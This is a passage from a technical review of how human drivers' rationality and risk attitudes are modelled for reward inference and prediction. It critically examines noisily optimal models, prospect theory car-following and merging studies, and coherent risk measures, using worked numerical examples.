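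They then computed another perfect demonstration, this time of keeping the cup away from a person's body, but the reward had no feature for distance from the body. The estimate spread over all possible weights and settled on the lowest values of β. The perfect behaviour looked random because the reward had no term for its purpose. Similarly, a driver who stays behind a slow lorry because the exit is near would appear irrational under a model that leaves out the driver's route.

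Bobu and colleagues use this as a warning signal. If β is low for every set of weights, the robot should stop and ask. They concede that the signal can fail with a richer set of features, because some combination may explain the behaviour fairly well by accident, and the missing feature then looks like slight noise.

Tracking error can have a similar effect. The fitted β would probably be lower if the same drivers were recorded with the tracking error of the raw NGSIM data instead of the smaller error of highD. The fitted reward weights might also differ, because tracking error distorts acceleration and jerk far more than speed.

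Pooling drivers is another cause. Suppose half the drivers in a recording value overtaking two points more than staying in lane, and the other half value it two points less. With β at one, each group makes its preferred choice 88% of the time. The combined recording has 50% overtakes, so the best single explanation is that drivers are indifferent between the two. Pinjari and Bhat note that ignoring such differences between travellers generally gives inconsistent estimates, so collecting more data does not bring them to the true values. Ignoring these differences also severely distorts the predicted probabilities.

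Systematic bias is harder to classify because it can change either β or θ. A driver who always brakes half a second too early looks much like one who puts extra weight on time gaps. In that case the bias changes θ, and β can stay high even though the driver is biased. If no combination of the available features reproduces the bias, β falls instead.

### Why a constant bias is not noise

Unlike random errors, a constant bias does not tend to cancel over many choices. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates this with a commuter who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the shortest, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. A noisily optimal model with a known reward treats each day as an independent draw, so on the fifth day it still predicts route B as confidently as on the first.

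Laidlaw and Dragan move the randomness from single trajectories to whole policies. A person has a policy π with probability

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but a person keeps the same policy from one choice to the next. Each observed action therefore changes the probabilities of the policies, by Bayes' rule, and with them the prediction for the next action.

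In a simplified example with invented numbers, a commuter has a 27% chance of being someone who usually takes route A and a 73% chance of being someone who usually takes route B. Both types take their usual route on 95% of trips. Before any trip is observed, the chance that the commuter takes route A is 29%. After one trip by route A, the chance that the next trip is also by route A is 84%. If the noise were independent across trips, that chance would still be 29%.

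The set of possible policies is too large to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the current state and a string of random numbers. Each string produces a different policy. They train the network to produce policies that earn high returns and differ from one another. A second network, trained on simulated runs of these policies, predicts a person's next action from their actions so far.

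They tested the method on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchen layouts, the noisily optimal model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy-based model was nearly as accurate as an imitation model trained on other people's games, although it learned each player's habits only from the current game, which lasted less than three minutes. Some players kept making the same poor move whenever the same situation came up.

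This is strong evidence against independent noise in that game, where the goal is clear and the experimenters know the reward. Inferring an unknown reward is harder, since an analyst who sees a commuter take route A every day may conclude that the commuter likes route A. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference but leave the test to future work. Traffic recordings are also difficult to use because a car that crosses the camera's view in 14 seconds may never face the same choice twice.

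### What fitting β repaired

Many studies set β to one without checking it. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) measured how much this worsens reward inference. The study simulated people moving through small grids of coloured squares, where the reward depended on the colours, and inferred that reward under three conditions. The default condition set β to one. The fitted condition first estimated β from tasks with known rewards, using five responses to each of four rewards. The oracle condition used the true model of the simulated person, including any bias. The score was regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward.

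When the simulated people were noisily optimal, fitting β worked about as well as knowing it, and much better than using the default if they were very erratic. Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. If someone picks an option one point worse than the best, the probability of that choice under the true reward is at most e to the power −β, which is 0.37 when β is one and 0.007 when β is five. A single slip can therefore almost rule out the true reward if β is set too high, while setting it too low only leaves the analyst unsure for longer.

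This asymmetry is consistent with β and θ being inseparable. Ghosal and colleagues compared a fixed list of 1,000 candidate rewards, so the weights could not grow or shrink to make up for a wrong β.

They then gave the simulated people biases from Chan and colleagues' earlier study, and here fitting β was only a partial repair:

| Bias of the simulated person | Fitted β compared with default |
|---|---|
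| Myopia: gives too little weight to later rewards | Lower regret |
| Extremal: attends mainly to the most intense moments | Lower regret |
| Optimism or pessimism: misjudges how likely good outcomes are | About the same regret |

A large gap often remained between the fitted condition and the oracle. The method suited myopia because the best β was nearly the same for every reward, so a value estimated on the known tasks carried over to the new one. Under optimism, the best β varied more between rewards, and at the strongest settings no combination of reward and noise came close to reproducing the biased behaviour.

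But a close fit did not guarantee that the inferred reward was correct. With extreme myopia, the noisily optimal model could fit the behaviour almost perfectly, but many different rewards fit about equally well, and the fitted condition still did worse than the oracle.

Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven real people on the grids. Fitting β helped when participants had to steer with deliberately slippery controls, but made little difference when they only had to say which of two paths was better. The experiment had no oracle condition because nobody knows the true biases of real people. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense because the same person can have a different β for each kind of task. The method also requires people to adopt a reward that the experimenter gives them, which is feasible in a driving simulator but not with recordings of strangers on a motorway.

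### A separate rationality parameter for each objective

A driver may be careful about following distance and careless about speed. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, therefore replace the single β with one parameter for each objective. They wanted to generate dangerous cut-ins for testing automated cars, and used three objectives: the distance to the car behind, the time to collision and progress. Each has a hand-made utility u between −1 and 1, and its own probability density

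p(u) = λ exp(λ(1 + u)) / (exp(2λ) − 1)

A large positive λ means the driver nearly always does well on that objective. A λ of zero means the driver chooses at random, and a negative λ means the driver tends to do badly. The signs of the three parameters define eight types of behaviour. For example, a driver with a negative λ for both safety objectives and a positive λ for progress cuts in fast, close and with little time to spare.

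Sarkar and Czarnecki represent a mixed population by giving each objective one positive λ, one negative λ and a mixing share, for nine parameters in all. They fitted the model to 80% of 74,449 cut-ins recorded by instrumented cars in Michigan and tested it on the rest. The model's quantiles correlated with those of the data at 0.98 for distance and 0.919 for time to collision. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because quantiles always run from low to high, so even a mediocre model gets a high correlation, and because the comparison covers the overall spread of cut-ins rather than any driver's decisions.

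Whether the extra parameters add anything depends on how the model combines the objectives. If it summed λu over the three objectives inside one exponential, each λ would just be a reward weight. Sarkar and Czarnecki instead average three separate probability densities, which is mathematically equivalent to a driver who picks one objective at random on each occasion and responds only to that. Such a driver never trades safety against progress, so the three parameters cannot measure how much progress a driver would give up for more safety.

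The negative values also bring back the sign-reversal ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. In this model, a driver who wants a safe distance but reliably fails to keep one is indistinguishable from a driver who likes to be close.

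## How does prospect theory describe the risks drivers take in car following?

A driver may follow too closely because they weight a small chance of a crash out of proportion to its probability, rather than because they like danger or make random mistakes. Prospect theory is the best-known account of how people's treatment of risk departs from expected utility, and researchers have used it to model how drivers speed up and slow down behind another car.

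### From expected utility to cumulative prospect theory

For an option with outcomes xⱼ, probabilities pⱼ and utilities u(xⱼ), the expected utility is

EU = Σ pⱼ u(xⱼ)

In expected utility theory, doubling the probability of an outcome doubles its contribution to expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, review experiments in which people break this rule. For example, raising a probability from 99% to 100% affects choices more than raising it from 10% to 11%. Their cumulative prospect theory (CPT) replaces both the utilities and the probabilities.

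In place of utility, CPT uses a value function that measures each outcome as a gain or loss x from a reference point:

v(x) = x^ρ for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^ρ for losses

When ρ is below one, each extra unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. When λ is above one, a loss matters more than an equal gain, which is called loss aversion.

In place of probability, CPT uses a weighting function:

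w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

When γ is one, w(p) equals p. When γ is 0.67, a 10% chance counts as about 0.17 and a 90% chance as about 0.76, so unlikely outcomes get too much weight and likely ones too little.

If there are several outcomes, CPT ranks them before it assigns weights. The worst loss gets w of its own probability. The next-worst loss gets w of the chance of doing at least that badly, minus the weight already assigned. Gains work the same way, starting from the best. In an invented example, a driver closes up on a slower car in the hope that it will move over:

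| Outcome | Probability | CPT weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save 2 seconds | 0.80 | 0.65 | 1.84 |
| Lose 2 seconds | 0.10 | 0.08 | −4.14 |
| Lose 6 seconds | 0.10 | 0.17 | −10.89 |

The two losses are equally likely, but the worse one gets twice the weight. Closing up saves 0.8 seconds on average, so a driver who maximises expected time saved would do it. The CPT total is about −1.0, so a CPT driver would stay back. The table uses 0.67 for γ, 0.88 for ρ and 2.25 for λ.

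The values of ρ and λ are medians from Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, in which 25 graduate students chose between gambles and sure amounts of money. Their median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the typical student wanted an even chance of winning $202. Students who avoided risk with gains tended, if anything, to seek it with losses. Because the students were not consistently cautious or bold, a questionnaire about gambles would be a poor way to set the parameters of a driver model.

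### Hamdar, Mahmassani and Treiber's model

In *From Behavioral Psychology to Acceleration Modeling*, Hamdar, Mahmassani and Treiber (2015) built a car-following model on the value function. They left out the rules that prevent collisions in standard models, so that a crash could result from the driver's choices.

At each moment the simulated driver considers a range of accelerations. The reference point is the present speed, which makes acceleration a gain and braking a loss. For an acceleration a, in metres per second squared, the value of the speed change is

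V(a) = a · [λ + ½(1 − λ)(1 + tanh a)] · (1 + a²)^((ρ − 1)/2)

This value function is close to a^ρ for hard acceleration and to −λ|a|^ρ for hard braking, as in prospect theory. The function tanh joins the two curves smoothly in between, without the kink that Tversky and Kahneman's value function has at the reference point. Very small gains and losses of speed therefore count almost equally.

The driver then estimates the chance of hitting the car in front within a horizon of τ seconds. The estimate assumes that the driver holds the chosen acceleration and that the leader keeps a constant speed, which the driver knows only roughly. If v is the driver's speed, Δv the speed at which the driver is closing in, s the gap and s₀ the minimum gap, the perceived chance is

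p(a) = Φ( [Δv + ½aτ − (s − s₀)/τ] / (αv) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α is the driver's uncertainty about the leader's speed, as a fraction of that speed. The total utility subtracts this chance multiplied by a crash weight C:

U(a) = V(a) − C · p(a)

Hamdar and colleagues began their fitting with λ = 4, ρ = 0.3, α = 0.08, τ = 5 seconds, s₀ = 3 metres and C = 100,000. To see how the terms balance at these values, suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 39 metres.

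| Acceleration (m/s²) | Value of speed change | Perceived crash chance (per million) | Crash penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.477 | 0.06 | 0.006 | −1.483 |
| −0.1 | −0.264 | 1.6 | 0.161 | −0.425 |
| 0 | 0 | 3.4 | 0.340 | −0.340 |
| +0.1 | 0.234 | 7.0 | 0.700 | −0.466 |
| +0.5 | 0.836 | 100 | 10.011 | −9.176 |

Keeping a constant speed is best. At a larger gap, the crash penalty would be smaller and speeding up slightly would pay.

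Finally, the driver picks an acceleration by the noisily optimal rule, with probability density proportional to exp(βU(a)). With β = 5, the acceleration in this example varies by about 0.1 m/s² around the best value. The deviations persist for about 20 seconds, so a driver going slightly too fast keeps doing so for a while. A separate formula limits acceleration as the driver nears a desired speed.

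The model uses only part of prospect theory. It uses the chance of a crash directly, without the probability weighting function w(p), and gives the crash a separate weight instead of evaluating it with the value function. The modeled driver is noisily optimal, dislikes losing speed more than not gaining it, and has a rough idea of the chance of a crash.

### What the motorway data showed

Hamdar and colleagues fitted the model to NGSIM recordings of Interstate 80 near San Francisco, using two 15-minute periods with 2,052 and 1,836 vehicles. For each driver, they simulated a car following the recorded leader, starting from the real car's gap and speed, and used a genetic algorithm to search for the parameters that best reproduced the real car's speed. The algorithm repeatedly combines and randomly alters the best parameter sets found so far.

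| Parameter | Starting value | Mean, first period | Mean, second period | Range, first period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on speed losses, λ | 4 | 3.97 | 3.85 | 0.2–9.8 |
| Crash weight, C | 100,000 | 97,077 | 97,556 | 50,000–149,000 |
| Horizon, τ (seconds) | 5 | 5.09 | 5.04 | 1–10.9 |
| Uncertainty about leader's speed, α | 0.08 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 0.01–0.46 |
| Rationality parameter, β | 5 | 5.33 | 5.37 | 1–10.9 |
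| Curvature, ρ | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0–1.9 |

Hamdar and colleagues conclude that drivers give losses of speed about four times the weight of gains. This would be stronger loss aversion than Tversky and Kahneman found with money. However, every average estimate is within 12% of its starting value in the search, which stopped as soon as the error fell below 15% or after 20 rounds without a clear improvement. The starting values came from earlier testing and may have been good guesses, but the averages are weak evidence for a λ of four until someone repeats the search from different starting points.

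The crash weight is even harder to interpret. For steady following, Hamdar and colleagues derive the approximation

(s − s₀)/v ≈ ατ √(2 ln C)

The crash weight appears in a logarithm under a square root, so large changes in it barely affect the gap. In the example above, making C ten times larger widens the gap from 39 to about 43 metres. Raising α from 8% to 8.9% has the same effect. A driver who minds a crash ten times as much keeps the same distance as one who is slightly less sure of the leader's speed. This is the ambiguity between planner and reward again, and recordings of steady traffic cannot resolve it.

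Simulated crashes also depended little on the crash weight C. When Hamdar and colleagues simulated a motorway bottleneck and lowered every driver's C in steps to 0.5, no crashes occurred. Giving every driver a five-second reaction time caused 27 crashes, and reaction times that varied around two seconds caused 249. So C is at best an indirect measure of how much drivers care about safety.

To check the fit, they took the most common parameter values from each period and applied them to every driver in the other. The average error in speed was 33% for the first period and 31% for the second. About half the drivers had errors below 30%, but some had errors of around 200%.

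Hamdar and colleagues consider a 30% error in speed reasonable by the standards of earlier studies, but those studies normally measure error in the gap, which can be much larger. For one car in Hamdar and colleagues' data, the speed error was 0.12 and the gap error 0.29. They had to use speed because tracking errors made some recorded gaps negative.

Hamdar and colleagues attribute most of the validation error to differences between drivers. When they fitted parameters to each driver individually, the squared error was 22% to 26% as large as it was with shared parameters. Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing a large part of the error to changes in each driver's behavior from one moment to the next. They used two standard models and city traffic recorded by a car with a radar sensor. The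 studies used different models and roads, but the method of Hamdar and colleagues probably overstates the differences between drivers. Eight parameters fitted to one short recording can capture some of that driver's temporary behavior, which then looks like a permanent trait. As with Huang and colleagues' motorway study, a test on a later stretch of each drive would help separate the two.

### How it compares with other models

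*A behavioral microeconomic foundation for car-following models* (2020) tests the value function most directly. It keeps the crash probability and crash weight but compares three ways to value a change in speed: the prospect-theory function and two functions that economists use for ordinary risk aversion. All three gave acceptable errors on recorded trajectories, and the prospect-theory function fitted best. This suggests that treating gains and losses of speed differently is useful, but the comparison doesn't test whether drivers distort probabilities.

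The better fit may also have a mechanical cause. Cars can brake much harder than they can accelerate, and drivers often brake because the car ahead forces them to. A function that treats braking separately could fit such data well even if drivers had no particular dislike of losing speed.

The model's main alternative is IDM, the standard car-following formula, which computes acceleration from a desired speed and a desired gap with only five parameters. *Modeling Car-Following Behavior on Urban Expressways in Shanghai* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2018) fitted five established models to 2,100 car-following periods from 42 drivers. IDM performed best and transferred well to traffic situations not used for fitting. The prospect-theory model would have to outperform IDM on the same trajectories to justify its extra parameters as a tool for prediction. Its advantage is that it can produce crashes,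 which IDM is designed to avoid.

In *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?*, Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues (2026) show that models with nearly identical error distributions can differ clearly when compared trajectory by trajectory, because each model does well on different drivers. They score a model by how often it is the best of the group minus how often it is the worst. They applied this score to 800 versions of IDM with additions such as perception errors, delays and anticipation. The same method could show which drivers, if any, a prospect-theory model explains better than IDM, which comparing average errors from separate studies would not.

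The prospect-theory model builds on a version from 2008. Talebpour, Mahmassani and Hamdar (2011) had already extended that version to two regimes in *Multiregime sequential risk-taking model of car-following behavior*, so that the surrounding traffic could affect how a driver makes decisions.

### Does the theory suit the task?

CPT does not specify the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman say that no formal theory explains how people frame a choice, so the modeller has to pick the reference point. Hamdar and colleagues used the present speed, but the desired speed would be just as plausible, and the choice can change whether CPT predicts cautious or bold driving. If a driver is doing 20 m/s and wants to do 30, staying behind the leader is neutral relative to the present speed but a loss of 10 m/s relative to the desired speed. CPT predicts that people facing a likely loss will take risks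 to avoid it.

The choice of reference point can even remove loss aversion from the model. *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2019) sets the reference utility to zero in its model of drivers entering a roundabout. This makes every outcome a gain, so the loss-aversion parameter λ has no effect. It is reasonable to estimate the reference point like any other parameter, or to try several and compare them on new data, but each additional free choice makes it easier for the theory to fit behaviour that it did not predict.

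The very small probability of a crash is a more serious problem. The smallest probability Tversky and Kahneman tested was 1%, and they recommend their formula only for probabilities between 5% and 95%. In the car-following example, the perceived chance of a crash was 3.4 in a million. Even that overstates the real danger, because it assumes that the driver will not react for five seconds.

If we apply the weighting function with γ at 0.69, a chance of 3.4 in a million counts as about 170 in a million, or 50 times as much. With γ at 0.61, it counts as about 136 times as much. Both figures extend the curve far beyond the data, and the small change in γ nearly triples the result. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Hamdar and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out w(p), but the choice to include it or not can greatly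 change the inferred weight on safety.

Drivers also learn about risk differently from people in gambling experiments. Tversky and Kahneman told their participants the odds, so the participants made what psychologists call decisions from description. In a decision from experience, people learn the odds by trying the options. They then often give rare events too little weight, the reverse of the usual CPT pattern, partly because they may never have seen those events. If an outcome has a 1% chance, 82% of people who try the option 20 times will never see it. Similarly, someone who has tailgated for years without a crash has little personal evidence that tailgating is dangerous.

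Defenders of CPT could reply that drivers also learn about risk from warnings, wrecks and near misses, which are far more common than their own crashes. A driver who has never seen a crash may have a wrong estimate of p but still weight that estimate as CPT predicts. An analyst could then keep w(p) and model how drivers learn the probability. The formula can also represent underweighting directly. With γ at 1.5, it gives a 10% chance a weight of only 0.034.

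These replies preserve the formula but weaken its predictions. If γ can be above or below one, CPT can describe a driver who exaggerates the danger of a crash or one who ignores it, and we cannot learn from gambling experiments which to expect on a motorway. Driving also differs from gambling in that most drivers probably see a safe following distance as a matter of skill as well as luck. Tversky and Kahneman note that people often prefer betting on something they feel competent at to betting on a chance event with the same probability.

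### A target level of felt risk

A rival view is that drivers adjust their speed and distance to keep risk or difficulty near a level that feels acceptable, without calculating gains, losses and probabilities. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (Kashifi, 2025) builds on the psychologist Ray Fuller's version, in which drivers compare the demands of the task with their own ability to handle it. A phone call makes driving harder, so the driver slows down or drops back. On an empty, straight road, the driver may speed up because the task feels too easy.

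Kashifi adds this idea to a version of IDM by measuring how stretched the driver is:

task saturation = vT/s

Here T is the driver's desired time gap. At 20 m/s with a desired gap of 1.5 seconds, saturation is 1 when the leader is 30 metres ahead and 1.5 when the leader is 20 metres ahead. In the model, risk-averse drivers leave more space when the task becomes too demanding, while risk-taking drivers drive as before. Kashifi fitted the model to normal and distracted driving in a simulator and to recordings of real traffic.

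This formula makes the theory easy to fit but hard to test, because saturation is just the desired time gap divided by the actual one. Keeping it at 1 means keeping the desired time gap, which IDM drivers already try to do. Testing the theory requires a separate measure of how difficult or risky the driving feels. In a 2023 study by Kochi and colleagues, which Kashifi cites, drivers' ratings of difficulty and felt risk were closely related whatever their experience, but their estimates of statistical risk depended on experience. This gives some support to the idea that felt risk is more basic to driving than probability, although the correlation does not show that drivers use difficulty or felt risk to choose their speed.

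In steady following, the two theories make similar predictions. Suppose the driver in the earlier example gets a better view of the leader, which halves α from 8% to 4%. Under the model of Hamdar and colleagues, the driver closes the gap from 39 to about 22 metres, and the perceived chance of a crash falls only from 3.4 to 1.7 in a million. The driver has used most of the extra safety to follow more closely, as someone with a target level of risk would. A better test would be to pay people in a simulator to arrive sooner and ask them repeatedly how risky the driving feels. As the payment rises, their ratings should stay about the same if they drive to a fixed target level of risk, but should increase if they trade speed against risk.

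## Do risk-sensitive models predict merging and yielding better?

A merging driver has to guess whether another driver will give way, and the chance of guessing wrong may be 10% or 30% rather than a few in a million. Tversky and Kahneman recommend their weighting function for probabilities in that range, so merging is a fairer test of prospect theory than steady car following. Few studies have run this test. The main one uses real traffic but includes no expected-utility model for comparison, and the experiments that do include one have no observed merging.

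### Sun and colleagues' roundabout study

Sun and colleagues predicted whether a car entering a roundabout would pass in front of a car already on it or yield. They used 67 pairs of cars from the INTERACTION recordings, all at one entrance where no stop sign forces the entering driver to wait.

In their model, yielding has a certain result. Passing can turn out in two ways. Either the other driver gives way, and the entering car takes its best path as if the road were clear, or the other driver keeps going, and the entering car has to brake. The bad outcome is therefore an aborted merge and never a crash. The chance that the other driver gives way is

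p = 1 / (1 + exp(T_own − T_other))

where each T is the time that car would need, at its present speed, to reach the point where the paths cross. If the entering car would get there two seconds earlier, p is 0.88. As long as the arrival times differ by less than about three seconds, p stays between 5% and 95%.

Sun and colleagues first learned their model's weights on speed, acceleration, jerk and safety from driving that involved no pass-or-yield decision, using maximum-entropy IRL with the Laplace approximation. They then held those weights fixed and used the pass-or-yield decisions to fit γ, which distorts the probabilities, and α, their symbol for the exponent of the value function.

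Learning the weights from undisturbed driving is a sensible way to separate preferences from biases. Such driving involves little risk, so a distorted view of risk should hardly affect the weights. The method assumes that drivers keep the same weights when another car is in the way. If other cars were far off in the undisturbed recordings, those recordings also contain little information about the weight on safety.

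The fitted values were α = 0.98 and γ = 0.67. With α so close to one, the value function is almost a straight line, and loss aversion has no effect because the reference utility is zero. Nearly all of the difference from expected utility therefore comes from γ, which is close to the 0.61 and 0.69 that Tversky and Kahneman found with gambles. The model weights an 88% chance that the other driver gives way as only 0.74, which discourages passing, and a 12% chance as 0.19, which encourages it. So the same γ can make a driver too cautious in one gap and too bold in another. In the prospect-balancing theory of speed choice that Rahmani and colleagues describe, by contrast, distorted probabilities favour caution.

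Sun and colleagues take their γ as evidence that drivers distort probabilities as people do in other domains, but nobody measured what the drivers believed. The value of p comes from the formula above, which gives each second of difference in arrival time a fixed weight. If that weight were half as large, a two-second advantage would give a p of 0.73 without any distortion, almost the same as the distorted 0.74. The match is worse at other time differences, but γ could still reflect an error in the analysts' formula rather than a bias in drivers.

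### How much the success rates prove

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Time-to-collision rule | 81.82% |
| CPT model | 95.45% |
| Neural network, frames shuffled | 97% |
| Neural network, whole pairs held out | 65% |

The neural network's two results differ because Sun and colleagues split the data in two ways. They cut the 67 encounters into 2,680 one-second frames, an average of 40 per encounter. When they shuffled the frames, the network was usually tested on encounters it had already seen during training. When they held out whole pairs of cars, which is the relevant test for predicting new drivers, the network scored 65%, worse than the simple rule.

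The CPT model has only two parameters in its second stage, so it can hardly memorise encounters. However, Sun and colleagues do not state which data split they used for it or how many cases they tested. CPT's 95.45% accuracy equals 21 out of 22, and the time-to-collision rule's 81.82% equals 18 out of 22. If there were 22 test cases, CPT predicted three more decisions correctly. If the models disagreed only on those three, and were in fact equally good, one or the other would get all three right a quarter of the time by chance. The same percentages on a larger test set would be stronger evidence.

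Even a solid advantage over this rule would not show that drivers distort probabilities. The rule predicts that the entering driver will pass with probability p, which it calculates with the same formula that the CPT model uses for the probability that the other driver gives way. The CPT model adds a learned utility function and two fitted parameters to this formula. The utility function alone might explain the whole gain.

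Setting α and γ to one turns the model into an expected-utility model with the same features, p and noisy choice, but Sun and colleagues did not report how well that version predicts. Without that comparison, the study supports using learned utilities to predict merging but provides almost no evidence for CPT in particular.

### An equation with the weights reversed

Equation 13 in the study, which gives the value of passing, also appears to contain an error. Under CPT, the good outcome should get the weight w(p) and the bad outcome the remainder, 1 − w(p). The printed equation has them the other way round:

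V(pass) = v(other gives way) · (1 − w(p)) + v(other keeps going) · w(p)

Read literally, this makes passing less attractive the more likely the other driver is to give way. In an invented example, a clear pass has a utility of 10, an aborted pass 2 and yielding 8. With the fitted α and γ, the chance that the driver passes is:

| Model | Would arrive 2 seconds earlier | Would arrive 2 seconds later |
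|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 74% | 1% |
| CPT, weights corrected | 48% | 1% |
| CPT, as printed | 2% | 60% |

A driver who followed the printed equation would reject good gaps and accept bad ones. A model with that flaw would be unlikely to predict 95% of real decisions correctly, so the error is probably a misprint rather than a mistake in the calculations.

Other formulas in the study support that reading, since Sun and colleagues can hardly have run them as printed. The printed loss function rewards a high probability of passing even when the driver yielded, so a program that followed it would ignore what drivers did. The safety feature lacks the minus sign the other features have, and would equal e^100 at a distance of ten metres.

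The success rates can therefore be accepted for now, but the published γ of 0.67 is less reliable. If the program did reverse the weights, that value would not measure the overweighting of unlikely events. Anyone who reuses the model should correct the equation and fit γ again.

### Stopping at a yellow light

Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, compared CPT with the noisily optimal model. Their evidence on driving comes from an online survey of 30 people in the United States. Participants imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would certainly pay a fine for returning the car late.

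Each participant made this choice under several conditions. The chance of a red light was 5% or 95%. Participants saw no probability, the exact probability, or a record of earlier drivers, such as 19 red lights for 380 cars that had accelerated. They had eight seconds per choice in one set of questions and no time limit in another.

At 5%, accelerating costs an average of $25 in tickets, and Kwon and colleagues treat it as the better choice. Most participants stopped anyway, as they did in every other condition. In control questions where one option was much better than the other, participants chose the better option 93% of the time, so they were not simply confused.

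The noisily optimal model cannot reproduce this pattern if the fines are the only rewards. According to a Stanford AI Lab post on the study, no setting of the rationality parameter makes the worse option more likely than the better one. At best, the model predicts an even split. CPT can predict that most people will stop by giving extra weight to the 5% chance of a ticket or to the size of the loss.

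Kwon and colleagues scored each model by the logarithm of its Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted shares are from the real ones, so lower scores are better. CPT averaged −5.7 and the noisily optimal model −3.3. If these are natural logarithms, the noisily optimal model's error is about the same as predicting an even split when 63% of people stop, and CPT's is about the same as predicting an even split when 54% do. CPT's advantage came entirely from the 5% condition. In the 95% condition, where stopping was the better choice, the two models were equally accurate.

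These choices were an easy test for CPT. It has six parameters, while the noisily optimal model has one, and Kwon and colleagues seem to have fitted and scored both models on the same answers. CPT also fitted their simulated drivers, who accelerate when the light will almost certainly turn red. This flexibility is useful, but because CPT can fit almost any split between two options, a good fit is weak evidence for it. A better test would be to fit the parameters to choices under one set of fines and predict choices under another.

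The reported statistical significance (p < 0.001) is also weaker evidence about people than it seems. The test appears to count 30 random draws of the fitted parameters in each of eight conditions as separate observations, so more draws would lower the p-value even with no additional participants. In a companion survey of 50 people, the corresponding test has the degrees of freedom expected from 30 draws rather than 50 people.

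A more basic problem is that participants may have considered more than the fines, since running a red light is also dangerous and illegal. Suppose the late fine were $50. A driver who minds running a red light as much as losing a further $600 would be right to stop, because a 5% chance of losing $1,100 costs $55 on average. The noisily optimal model would then predict stopping without any distortion of risk. The survey shows that people are more cautious than the two fines imply, but it cannot show whether this comes from how they treat risk or from a dislike of running red lights.

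For an automated car waiting to turn left, the reason for another driver's choice may not matter much if the car predicts it correctly. Kwon and colleagues found some practical benefit from such predictions in a task with a robot arm. People could build a stable tower of cups for 20 points or an unstable one for an average of 21, and they built the stable one in 75% of trials. When the robot used cumulative prospect theory (CPT) to anticipate this, the ten participants finished faster. Kwon and colleagues note that the method needs the rewards and probabilities in advance and that their experiments involved only single decisions. Merging can involve several decisions, because a driver can start to go, look again and change course.

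### Coherent risk measures

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, observed people making a series of decisions in a driving simulator. They used coherent risk measures, which come from finance, instead of CPT.

A risk measure turns an uncertain cost Z into a single number. It is coherent if it obeys four rules:

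- An option that costs no more than another, whatever happens, has no more risk.
- Adding a fixed cost adds the same amount to the risk.
- Multiplying every cost by a positive number multiplies the risk by that number.
- The risk of two costs together is no greater than the sum of their separate risks.

When there are finitely many outcomes, every measure that obeys these rules has the form

risk(Z) = max over q in P of Σ qⱼZⱼ

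P is a set of probability distributions called the risk envelope. The driver plans for the distribution in P with the highest expected cost. If P contains only the true distribution, risk is the expected cost. If P contains all possible distributions, the driver plans for the worst case. Conditional value-at-risk, a common measure between these extremes, is the average cost in the worst 10%, or some other share, of cases.

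In an invented example, a driver can follow an unpredictable car closely or hang back:

| What the leader does | Probability | Cost of following closely | Cost of hanging back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 1 | 4 |
| Accelerates | 0.3 | 2 | 5 |
| Brakes | 0.3 | 8 | 4 |
| Changes lane | 0.1 | 2 | 4 |

Following closely has an expected cost of 3.5, against 4.3 for hanging back. If the envelope includes any chance of braking from 0.3 to 0.6, with the other chances shrinking in proportion, the risk of following closely rises to 5.4 while that of hanging back stays at 4.3. This driver therefore hangs back, even though the costs have not changed.

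If the envelope includes the true probabilities, the risk cannot be lower than the expected cost. A driver modeled this way can therefore be risk-neutral or cautious but not risk-seeking, whereas CPT allows both caution and risk-seeking. The third rule also means that multiplying every cost by ten does not change the driver's choices, apart from random error.

The envelope and the weights are hard to infer together because the conditions for an optimal action contain only products of a probability and a weight. In principle, the probabilities and weights can be separated when several features vary across several outcomes. The probabilities sum to one, so adding the products for one feature gives its weight, and adding the products for one outcome gives its probability. Products recovered from data may not separate so neatly. For the driving experiment, Singh and colleagues fitted both the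 envelope and the weights by maximum likelihood.

Ten people used a steering wheel and pedals to follow a leader. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader chose one of the four manoeuvres in the table at random, with those same probabilities. Singh and colleagues told them to follow as closely as possible without colliding. Participants knew the four manoeuvres but not how likely each was. After participants had practised for a minute, the researchers used one minute of driving to fit the model and another to test it.

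Their baseline was a noisily optimal model with the same features and two-stage planning as the risk-sensitive model, but with expected cost calculated under the true probabilities. The roundabout study had no such baseline. The risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars better for all ten people, with errors 2.6% to 22.0% lower, and about 11% lower on average. It predicted forward speed better for nine of the ten, and the two models were practically tied for the tenth.

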